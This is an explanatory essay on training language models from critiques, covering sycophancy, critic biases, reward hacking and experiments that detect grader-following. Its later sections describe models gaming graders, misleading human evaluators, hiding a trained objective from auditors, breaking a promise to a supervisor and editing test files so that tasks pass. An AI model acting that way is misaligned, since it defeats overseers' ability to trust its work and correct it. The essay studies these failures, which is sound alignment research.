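FCP does not seem to have been independently replicated or tested head-to-head against later methods yet. The extensions Luo and colleagues proposed also remain to be tried. One is to show the model a few examples of a particular user's feedback so that it can adapt to that user, which would bring it close to a critic-following policy by design. In most later work on learning from critiques, the model instead sees a critique of an attempt it has already made, works out what it should have written, and then trains to write that without any critique in the prompt.

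Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model writes a program, and the environment returns feedback such as "division by zero" on line 73. The same model then reads its program again with the feedback in the prompt. It doesn't write a new program, but recalculates how likely it would be to choose each token of the old one. The training signal for a token is

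log [ P(token | question, feedback, text so far) / P(token | question, text so far) ]

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the signal is log(0.125), or about −2.1, and training makes that token less likely even without feedback. Most tokens get a signal near zero, whereas GRPO penalizes every token of a failed program equally.

On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO also helped on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right. There the model compared its failed attempts with its successful ones and averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% with GRPO. The method needs a model that can make sense of feedback. SDPO's advantage grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

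SDPO can also learn before any attempt has succeeded. On nine very hard problems, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeatedly sampling from the original model. A model conditioned on praise has nothing to imitate on such a problem until an answer earns some praise, though it may still learn from other problems. According to Hübotter and colleagues, a feedback-conditioned policy uses feedback as a goal, whereas SDPO uses it as information about whether the attempt reached the goal.

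Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model write a full revision. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers a question, the much larger Qwen3-235B critiques the answer, and Llama tries again with the critique in view. Training then makes good revisions more likely as first answers. How strongly it does so depends on a separate reward:

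weight = reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

If a quarter of the first attempts at a puzzle are right, a correct revision gets a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25, so training discourages wrong revisions. In the second method, feedback modeling, the model does ordinary reinforcement learning and also learns to predict the critic's critiques.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Feedback modeling |
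|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (scored 1–10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Learning from revisions depends on the words of the critique. It did considerably worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct.

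The success of feedback modeling is a little surprising, because Luo and colleagues had tried something similar and it failed. When they trained their base model only to predict GPT-5-nano's critiques, its average score in mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They blame the vagueness of the critiques. Song and colleagues' critiques point to particular mistakes, and their model keeps practising the task while it learns to predict them. A model that can predict its critic has one of the abilities it would need to follow that critic. Song and colleagues use this ability harmlessly, by having the model critique and revise its own answers, which helps for a few rounds and then levels off.

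### False praise and false criticism

A mistaken critic harms these methods in different ways. One example is the critic who accepts the bad proof that n² + n + 41 is always prime. When developers condition on praise, the model learns to write proofs like that one when a user prompts it with praise. In learning from revisions, the praise gives the model nothing to correct, so its second proof will probably be wrong too. If the reward is a gold label, training then makes such a proof less likely, whatever the critic thought of it. SDPO has no separate reward for the revision, so its result depends on whether the praise raises the probability the model assigns to what it wrote.

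Now suppose the critic objects to a valid counterexample. When a model is conditioned on praise, the counterexample goes into the data with a harsh critique. The model loses a good example, but it doesn't learn to write the bad proof when asked for praise. A model that revises its work in response to criticism may accept the objection and learn to avoid the right answer. Conditioning on praise is therefore more vulnerable to false praise than learning from criticism is, but less vulnerable to false criticism, the danger that Tayal and colleagues warn of.

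An example in Hübotter and colleagues' paper shows how easily this could happen. A user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model's answer includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rereads its answer with this feedback, it rates the part of the code that includes n lower, which Hübotter and colleagues present as the model finding its error. But most people would say that the numbers from 1 to n include n, so the first answer was a reasonable reading of the request. The model gave it up because the critic wanted something else. That is the right response if the critic knows what the user meant, but otherwise the model has learned a mistake.

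In the main experiments, the feedback came from running the code, so it could hardly be wrong about an error message, but it could be incomplete. Training uses a random half of the tests that decide the model's final score, and a program that passes that half counts as a correct solution for other attempts to learn from, even if it would fail the rest. Both papers also avoid needless criticism of right answers. In SDPO, an attempt that passes its tests serves as its own example solution, and Song and colleagues normally end the exchange once the first answer earns full reward.

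Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn nothing useful from misleading feedback, and they leave tasks without a reliable check to future work. Other recent methods avoid the problem by giving the critic the answer. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), the critic receives a full reference solution, copies the model's correct steps and fixes the rest. In one experiment in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026), a model criticises its own failed attempts at science questions. It receives only the letter of the right option, so it has to find the flaw in its reasoning on its own.

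A critic can still find real errors without seeing the answer. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied a larger model that teaches a smaller one. The teacher's success rate fell from 82% when it worked alone to 29% when it had to continue from late in a student's wrong solution to the same problems. Half of those failures ended in the student's wrong answer. But when the teacher was asked to list the errors in such a solution, without the reference answer, between 73% and 81% of the errors it listed were real, even for solutions from which it almost never recovered. So a model can recognise a mistake that it would accept if asked to continue the solution. However, the rest of its objections were unfounded, and the study didn't count the errors it missed, which are the source of false praise.

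In the training method built on this finding, the critic does get the reference answer. The student sees both the critique and the answer, and rewrites its solution from the last error. With this method, the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter student on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.1% to 54.7%. The average was 0.85 points lower when the student saw only the critique, and 5.9 points lower when it saw only the answer. With only the answer, the student did worse than with ordinary teaching, probably because it learned to state a given result without deriving it.

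Creative writing has no answer key, so a model has to judge the results. In Song and colleagues' experiments, learning from revisions raised the score for stories on LitBench by 4.6 points out of 10. The same trained model gained only 1.0 point on WritingBench, which uses GPT-4.1-mini as its judge and includes many other kinds of writing. Part of the gap surely comes from the unfamiliar tasks, since the model was trained only on stories. The model may also have learned what one judge scores highly in a story, but we can't separate the two explanations using these scores because both predict the same pattern.

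When the same judge critiques and scores the outputs, training lacks the protection that a gold label gives. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge gives each output a reward and a written comment, the model writes a second version with the comment in view, and the model is trained on both versions. If the judge favors some feature, its comment can lead the model to add that feature, and its reward can then count the addition as an improvement.

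## Where praise and success come apart

The harm from a flawed critic depends on which wrong outputs it praises and how often. Most measurements come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the critic is a person or a reward model. Some studies measure what these critics prefer. Others measure how a model behaves after training on those preferences. Their results apply less directly to conditioning on praise, because the model's behavior also depends on the training method.

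### What people reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined which features of a response predict people's preferences, using 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. For each pair, a person had chosen the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then used these comparisons to predict people's choices. The statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, roughly matching a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

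All else being equal, people were more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's beliefs and preferences, and also if it was truthful. No single feature changed the chance that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but not always the most predictive.

A preference of 56 to 44 is small, but repeated conditioning could enlarge it, as happened with concision in Luo and colleagues' experiments. But the critic's preference for truth would grow in the same way, so a preference for agreement does harm mainly where the user is wrong and the critic favors agreement more strongly than truth.

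In newer data, the preference for agreeable or longer responses looks less general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) applied a sycophancy grader to up to 50,000 examples from each of three preference datasets. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and one dataset, with annotators from five countries, showed almost no overall preference for agreeable responses. Any preference that did exist depended on the mix of claims, users and annotator instructions. Length had little effect in the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, where preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

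*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that a forced choice hides their uncertainty. It recommends letting them answer "cannot judge". This would suit conditional training well, because the model could learn which outputs receive that answer without treating them as praised.

### Convincing agreement against a correction

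Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where agreement and truth conflict. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They then used the reward model from the training of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, to score responses that agreed with the user and responses that corrected them. Agreement scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45% of the time.

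These figures are closer to a worst case than an everyday error rate, because each agreeing response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The 95% also partly reflects a preference for explanation, since the bare corrections had none. Lack of knowledge may account for some of the 45%. The researchers ranked the misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 gave that they were true, so the hardest ones are those a similar model might mistake for true.

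Crowd workers generally preferred the explained corrections too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the users who had stated the misconceptions, and they had no internet access to check the facts. Some were probably persuaded by a good argument for something false. A critic who flatters the user and one who doesn't know better have the same effect on conditional training, because both add praise for a falsehood to the data.

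### Keeping the best of many

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and a critic picks the best. This is a form of conditioning on the praise "better than the other N − 1 attempts". An ideal conditional model trained on that verdict would produce the same distribution of responses as best-of-N sampling. Evidence from best-of-N therefore applies to conditioning more directly than evidence from reinforcement learning does.

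Sharma and colleagues had the Claude 2 reward model choose among up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3. They measured how often the chosen response gave a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and how often it repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Both became less common as the number of responses to choose from grew, so selecting more strongly for praise made the chosen responses more truthful on these tasks.

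However, the same reward model made consistently less sycophantic choices when the researchers put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful responses and the assistant agrees. The network was the same, so the improvement can't have come from extra knowledge. Some of its errors without the exchange must have come from rewarding something other than truth.

A harder test used a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the response that the ordinary reward model chose from 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect critic would have reduced this to about 25%, presumably because in those cases none of the 4,096 responses corrected the misconception.

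The trained policy did worse than the selection experiments suggest. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to adjust its feedback to please them. But it was already sycophantic before this stage, so its earlier training must also have contributed.

### When agreement grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this kind of optimisation makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and define a policy's sycophancy as the average probability that it agrees with the user. This definition excludes mistakes unrelated to the user's opinion.

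Their central result is the covariance formula from the proof example, with agreement in place of task success. For reinforcement learning with a weak push towards reward, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones. Conditioning on praise gives a simpler version that holds exactly. Let a be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree with the false belief. Then

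change in agreement = a(1 − a) · (praise rate for agreeing − praise rate for correcting) / overall praise rate

Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and the critic praises 50% of the agreeing responses and 40% of the corrections. The overall praise rate is 42%, so one round of conditioning on praise raises the agreement rate to 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.42, or 23.8%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time because it assigned high probability to the right answer, conditioning with the same critic would raise the rate to only 1.2%.

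With stronger optimisation, the outcome depends less on the average reward and more on the most rewarded responses. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can therefore reverse the direction in which agreement changes. For example, suppose the critic praises every correction half the time. It praises three quarters of the agreeing responses only 20% of the time, but the other quarter are so persuasive that it praises them 90% of the time. Agreement starts at 20% and falls to 15.8% after one round of conditioning, so developers who checked for sycophancy at that point would see an improvement. But agreement then rises to 18.9, 27.4, 39.8 and 54.2% over the next four rounds.

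In the same paper, they trace the reward gap back to the raters' choices between responses. They take the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one and average this over all such pairs. If the usual statistical model of preferences fits the raters, the learned reward favours agreement exactly when this average is positive. The reward can therefore favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative.

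They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be worse if the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, since someone with a misconception may prefer to hear it confirmed. The conjecture matters for Luo and colleagues' proposal to learn from the comments of real users, who often judge answers to their own questions.

### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how common these gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user asked "Are you sure?" after the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all.

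These reward models gave correction the higher average score on most prompts, but they favoured agreement on about 30–40%, and on slightly more when the user challenged the model. A single overall measure of their quality would hide this difference. One weakness is that the model wrote the responses to instructions, which told it to agree in half of them, so they may differ from what it would write unprompted.

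They then split the prompts by whether agreeing responses had scored higher, and applied best-of-N sampling. As N increased, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others. Choosing responses by the same scores should produce nearly this result, but a different model had written the responses used to split the prompts, so the difference in scores seems to carry over between models. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

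The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its original level, and Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible. For a model conditioned on praise, the equivalent is to discard some of the praised responses that agree. In the first example, where the praise rates were 50% and 40%, developers would drop a fifth of the praised agreeing responses from the training data, and agreement would stay at 20%.

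The correction requires developers to detect agreement reliably and know which users are wrong. It also leaves the original sycophancy in place. The researchers didn't test it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

### A disputed experiment on misleading people

A model could also learn to make its wrong answers more convincing, whatever the user believes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that ordinary training has this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two tasks with gold labels. In QuALITY, a model answers a two-choice question about a long passage and argues for its answer, and in APPS, it writes a program. They trained the models by reinforcement learning, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

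The 35 people who judged the QuALITY answers could read the passage but had only three minutes. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. These are the shares of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct:

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
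|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS (the paper writes both as percentages), while the models' accuracy barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the student evaluators' simple tests but failed the full set. When the researchers trained on the gold labels instead, accuracy improved and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after the original training. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

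In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. On QuALITY, the reward model never saw the passage, so it couldn't check answers against it. The model being trained saw only the opening of the passage, and GPT-4o classified 86–88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. Because neither model could reliably identify the right answer, training could reward little besides persuasive writing.

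They reran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both models the whole passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, rewrote the prompts and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. The reward rose with accuracy, so they found no support for the original claim.

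Chandna and colleagues go too far, however, when they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy dropped to about chance, but the reward didn't rise at the expense of accuracy as it had in the original study. The new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove that pattern. They also didn't repeat the human study, so they didn't measure whether people still accept more wrong answers after the corrected training.

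The LessWrong version of the critique includes a reply from the original authors. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that many developers with limited computing power also shorten their inputs. They never instructed the model to deceive anyone, and they still describe the deception as unintended.

The paper claims to study a standard training pipeline, and most readers would assume that such a pipeline gives the model the text it has to answer questions about. An appendix table lists the reward model's input without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the trained model's input, so the omission looks like shorthand. Many critics can't check what they read, and the QuALITY result is better evidence about them than about ordinary training.

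A wrong answer also doesn't show which policy the model learned if the model didn't have the relevant part of the passage. It had to guess, so the error isn't evidence that it favored the critic's tastes over a correct answer it could have given.

The APPS result is stronger. The program descriptions were too long for the model's input in about 30–35% of cases, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward, passing two easy tests, was designed to imitate how the students checked programs. It matched the students' judgments nearly as well as those judgments matched each other.

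The dispute also leaves the figures in the "before" column mostly unaffected. Before any reinforcement learning, people with limited time accepted 30–47% of wrong outputs. If developers had used these judgments as critiques, they would have labeled all the accepted outputs as good work. The share would probably differ for other tasks, and for critics with more time.

### Models as critics

Luo and colleagues used a language model as their critic, and such critics have their own tastes. One of these, a preference for whatever the user likes, comes from the same training that makes assistants agreeable. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants from 2023 to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, sometimes adding a sentence such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the argument". Comments on the same text were more positive when the user claimed to have written it or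 to like it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

Leniency usually increases a critic's praise for bad work the most, though it would do no harm if it increased praise for every output equally. If a model is right 40% of the time and a critic praises 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, one round of conditioning on praise raises the success rate to 86%. If the critic is told that the user wrote the answers and then praises 98% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, the success rate reaches only 57%. Developers who want useful critiques should therefore not tell the critic who wrote the output or who likes it.

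Critics also commonly favor confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how reward models treat expressed confidence as a sign of quality, which encourages models to replace hedged answers with firm ones even when they are unsure. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that even state-of-the-art reward models show sycophancy and overconfidence, and that they respond to the writing styles of particular models. A critic with these biases might accept a firm but false conclusion about n² + n + 41.

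Language-model judges also tend to favour longer responses, but it is hard to say how much of this is a mistake, because longer responses can contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that the reward from an uncorrected reward model levels off beyond roughly 100 tokens, as we would expect if extra text adds less and less. It also cites evidence that flaws involving length and sycophancy are closely related inside a reward model, and that training a model to exploit one increases the other. Removing one taste from the critiques, as Luo and colleagues did with length, may therefore leave related tastes in place or redirect the model towards them.

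Many judges prefer their own outputs or those of related models. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that earlier work found a preference of 10–25% for the judge's own family, compared with 5–15% based on response order. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons can confuse this bias with quality, since related models may have written better answers. Tasks with checkable answers help separate the two. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that merely labelling responses as the judge's own or another model's biases its judgments in both directions.

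If all the training outputs come from one model, a critic's general preference for that model's family changes little, because it raises the praise for every output. The preference would matter more if developers mixed outputs from several models, because the conditional model would then learn to imitate whichever source the critic found familiar.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

These studies mostly measure choices and scores, but a model conditioned on critiques also learns from the critic's words. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two responses and explain why, then compared the explanations with critiques written by people. Even when the choice was right, the explanation was flawed 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% for one smaller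 model that specialises in judging.

In one example, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. A model judge calls both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. A human critic also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors. The two critiques have the same effect on training that uses only the choice, but conditional training on the judge's critique pairs the second response with the words "factually correct".

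The human critique isn't a perfect standard, and Wang and colleagues count an explanation as flawed if it raises only minor points and misses the main one. They also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the critiques, although the version that compared only the main points was right on 92% of 49 hand-labelled examples. Still, errors like these would help explain why Luo and colleagues' model treated "correct" as part of a general impression. Their critic knew the final answers, however, so it should have erred mainly in its remarks about rigour and clarity.

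### From maximising a reward to conditioning

A small flaw in a critic can do far more damage under reinforcement learning than under conditioning. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* using Sudoku, where a model has to complete a partly filled grid. They labelled 500,000 grids as valid and 500,000 as invalid, but 500 of the "valid" grids were invalid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in a 7.

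A classifier trained on these labels classified 99.3% of test grids correctly, but it labelled every one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7 as valid. After reinforcement learning with this classifier as the reward, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained to imitate the grids labelled "valid" produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

Imitating the grids labelled "valid" is the same as one round of conditioning on that label. Only 0.1% of those grids were mislabelled, so an ideal model would be wrong 0.1% of the time, and most of the imitator's failures must have come from the limits of a small network. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for new grids that the classifier wrongly labelled valid. Ending a grid in 7 is also much easier than solving it, which is probably why the model learned to do that.

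Conditioning loses some of this protection once the critic judges the model's new outputs, as in the second stage of Luo and colleagues' method. The model would then train on every invalid grid that ends in 7 as if it were valid. The formula doesn't predict a collapse if the classifier praises these grids and valid ones equally, but a real network might still drift towards grids that end in 7 if the final 7 is easy to learn and valid grids are hard.

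Evidence from people's own conversations concerns both critics and policies. In *PRISM-X* (2026), personalised fine-tuning raised a model's sycophancy score from 2.17 to 2.70 in the baseline type of conversation, and its responses grew from about 880 to 1,180 characters. Users also tended to prefer more sycophantic responses, though less strongly after controlling for length. That preference would affect any method that uses those users as critics. The size of the model's increases depends on how the researchers trained it, so it doesn't predict the effect of conditioning.

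Conditioning also lets users choose which praise to ask for. Sharma and colleagues' reward model became less sycophantic when the conversation included a request for truth, and users might benefit similarly from asking for a response that would earn "corrects my mistake" instead of "excellent". This would work only if the critic had reserved that comment for responses that really corrected a mistake.

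## Whether models learn to aim at the critic

A critic that favours agreement, confidence or length can teach a model either fixed habits or a general aim of pleasing the critic. The two look alike until the model learns something new about the critic, such as that it now prefers short answers.

An informative experiment therefore changes what a model believes about its critic without rewarding it for acting on that belief. Researchers have done this in two ways, both with an automated critic.

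### Fifty-two invented biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set out to build a model that aims at its critic. They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. In one, reward models rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. In another, they penalise health advice that tells people to see a doctor.

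The first of three training stages used 522,670 synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, from a fictional world in which an Oxford study had discovered these errors. The documents made clear that users dislike the resulting behaviour. After this stage, the model gave the right answers on a multiple-choice test about this world an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% for the original model.

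The researchers then gave the model supervised training on answers that exploited 47 of the errors. To produce these answers, they told the model to maximise its reward-model score and let it plan in private notes. They removed the instruction and the notes from the training text, along with every conversation in which one of the other five errors could have come up. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for exploiting the 47 errors and penalise it heavily for any mention of reward-model errors.

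The five held-out errors included a supposed liking for poems followed by extra rhymes about the poem itself, and for a colour word in every Spanish answer. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would have no reason to do these things. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the chance:

| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
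| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised training | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Some recipes contain chocolate anyway, so the original rates aren't zero. Exploitation of the held-out errors more than doubled after the document stage, although no later stage rewarded it. Over half of that increase came from supervised training.

When Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the documents about reward models, the model showed these behaviours much less often. The effect therefore depended on what the model had read, and a general oddness learned from the 47 odd habits doesn't fully explain it. Two other choices of held-out errors gave similar results.

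In another test, the model learned about a new taste only from its prompt. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor code blocks even where they serve no purpose. The model then answered a question about a different article, such as one on solar panels, and the researchers checked whether it used a code block. For comparison, they used articles that attributed the same kind of taste to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Before the supervised stage, the model's behavior hardly depended on whose taste the article described. During the supervised and reinforcement stages, the model became increasingly likely to act on the tastes of reward models in particular. This is a fairly pure case of critic-following, because the model used a fact about the critic that it had only just read.

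Even at the end, the model missed more than half of its chances to exploit the held-out errors. It may have failed to recall the errors at the right moment, since private notes had helped an earlier version recall and apply them.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers designed the training to produce this result. The answers in the supervised stage came from a model told to maximise its score, so they were already examples of critic-following. The documents also spelled out the critic's tastes, which a real model would usually have to infer. The experiment shows that a model can learn a general aim from examples that cover only part of it, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such an aim.

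It also shows that asking a model about its aims can fail to reveal them. After supervised training, the model mentioned reward models in 23% of its answers when asked why it used an unusual naming style in Python. Reinforcement learning then trained it to hide this. Four teams, who didn't know how the model had been trained, tried to find its aim. The three with access to its weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send it prompts, and failed after more than 70 hours. Ordinary models aren't trained to hide their aims, but their explanations may be unreliable for other reasons, for example because they can't identify the causes of their behavior.

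### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues wanted a test for models whose aims nobody had chosen in advance. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be the simplest approach, but the model might not believe an odd claim, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain kind of loop, or might recognise the prompt as a test. In one of their transcripts, a model appeared loyal to the user but took the user's side because it thought graders would reward this.

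Their solution is contrastive synthetic document finetuning. It puts the belief into the model's weights through further training on invented documents, as Marks and colleagues did, but with two copies of the model and two conflicting authorities. Suppose the authorities are the grader and the users, and the choice is between two ways of building a list in Python, a one-line list comprehension or an explicit loop:

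1. The researchers describe a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second world with the preferences reversed.
2. A language model turns each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents of many kinds, such as memos, articles and papers. The documents describe what the authority wants, but not how AI models respond, because a model might simply imitate that.
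3. One copy of the model trains on the documents from the first world, and the other copy on those from the second.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

If R is the share of solutions with comprehensions, the result is

gap = logit R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − logit R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

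where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)), also called the log-odds. Log-odds make it possible to compare features that start at different rates. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5, because a rate that is already high has less room to rise.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences more than the users', and a negative gap means the reverse. A taste-following model should have a gap near zero, because it keeps its habits whatever the grader is said to prefer. But a gap near zero could also mean that the model gives the grader and the users equal weight, or that it failed to recall the documents during the task.

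### Why changing one belief isn't enough

Højmark and colleagues first tried changing a single authority's preference. They tested this on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and the method couldn't identify that authority. The models changed their coding style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

The models' written reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had read that EU law requires comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, so it used comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, because a belief about one authority's wishes becomes a belief about another's.

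Belief transfer can be reasonable. If a grader rewards comprehensions, the developers who built it probably like them too, so even a model that cares only about the developers might start using them. The same applies to praise. If a model reads that the critic likes short proofs and then writes one, it may be trying to please the critic, or it may have concluded that the user wants short proofs. Giving the critic and the user opposite preferences removes this ambiguity.

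To check the revised method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. For the copy trained to please the grader, the two sets of documents changed the share of solutions that used comprehensions by 81 percentage points when the grader and users disagreed.

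The method was less successful with the model trained to please users. On three other sets of tasks, this model slightly favoured the grader when the grader and users conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this model had learned its new aim least well. That is plausible, because the model's preferences did move towards users, but the evidence that the method detects grader-following is still stronger than the evidence that it detects loyalty to users.

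### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that the public used.

In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and then faces a coding task that it can complete only by breaking the promise. Some copies had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Others had read the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

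| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high when the grader was supposed to reward finishing, while the early checkpoint's were about twice as high. If the late checkpoint had followed the leadership's wishes, it would have broken the promise more often in the second column.

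The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task therefore changed little, while documents describing a grader that rewards honesty almost stopped the behaviour. The checkpoint may already have been acting as if graders reward finished tasks. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break the promise much less often, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

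The documents described situations similar to the test, which may have made the effect larger than it would be elsewhere. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a report, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

In the broader tests on coding style, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three style choices and every pair among four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

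The stable gaps between other authorities don't quite rule out that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better. If a model gives users and the leadership equal weight, the gap between them will be zero however well it absorbs the documents. But a slight preference for the grader would become more visible as the model absorbed them better. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, and concluded that neither accounts for the rise.

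### Models that cheat on tests

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned during reinforcement learning on programming tasks to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. This could be a narrow habit. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to use more comprehensions after reading that the grader likes them.

But the version of gpt-oss-120b that cheats did shift further towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues measured the average shift when the grader disagreed with each of the other three authorities. For comprehensions on short Python tasks, it was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheats. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The smaller increase fits Redwood's impression that the training affected this model less deeply, though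 documents about OpenAI's grader may also have less effect on a model that OpenAI didn't make.

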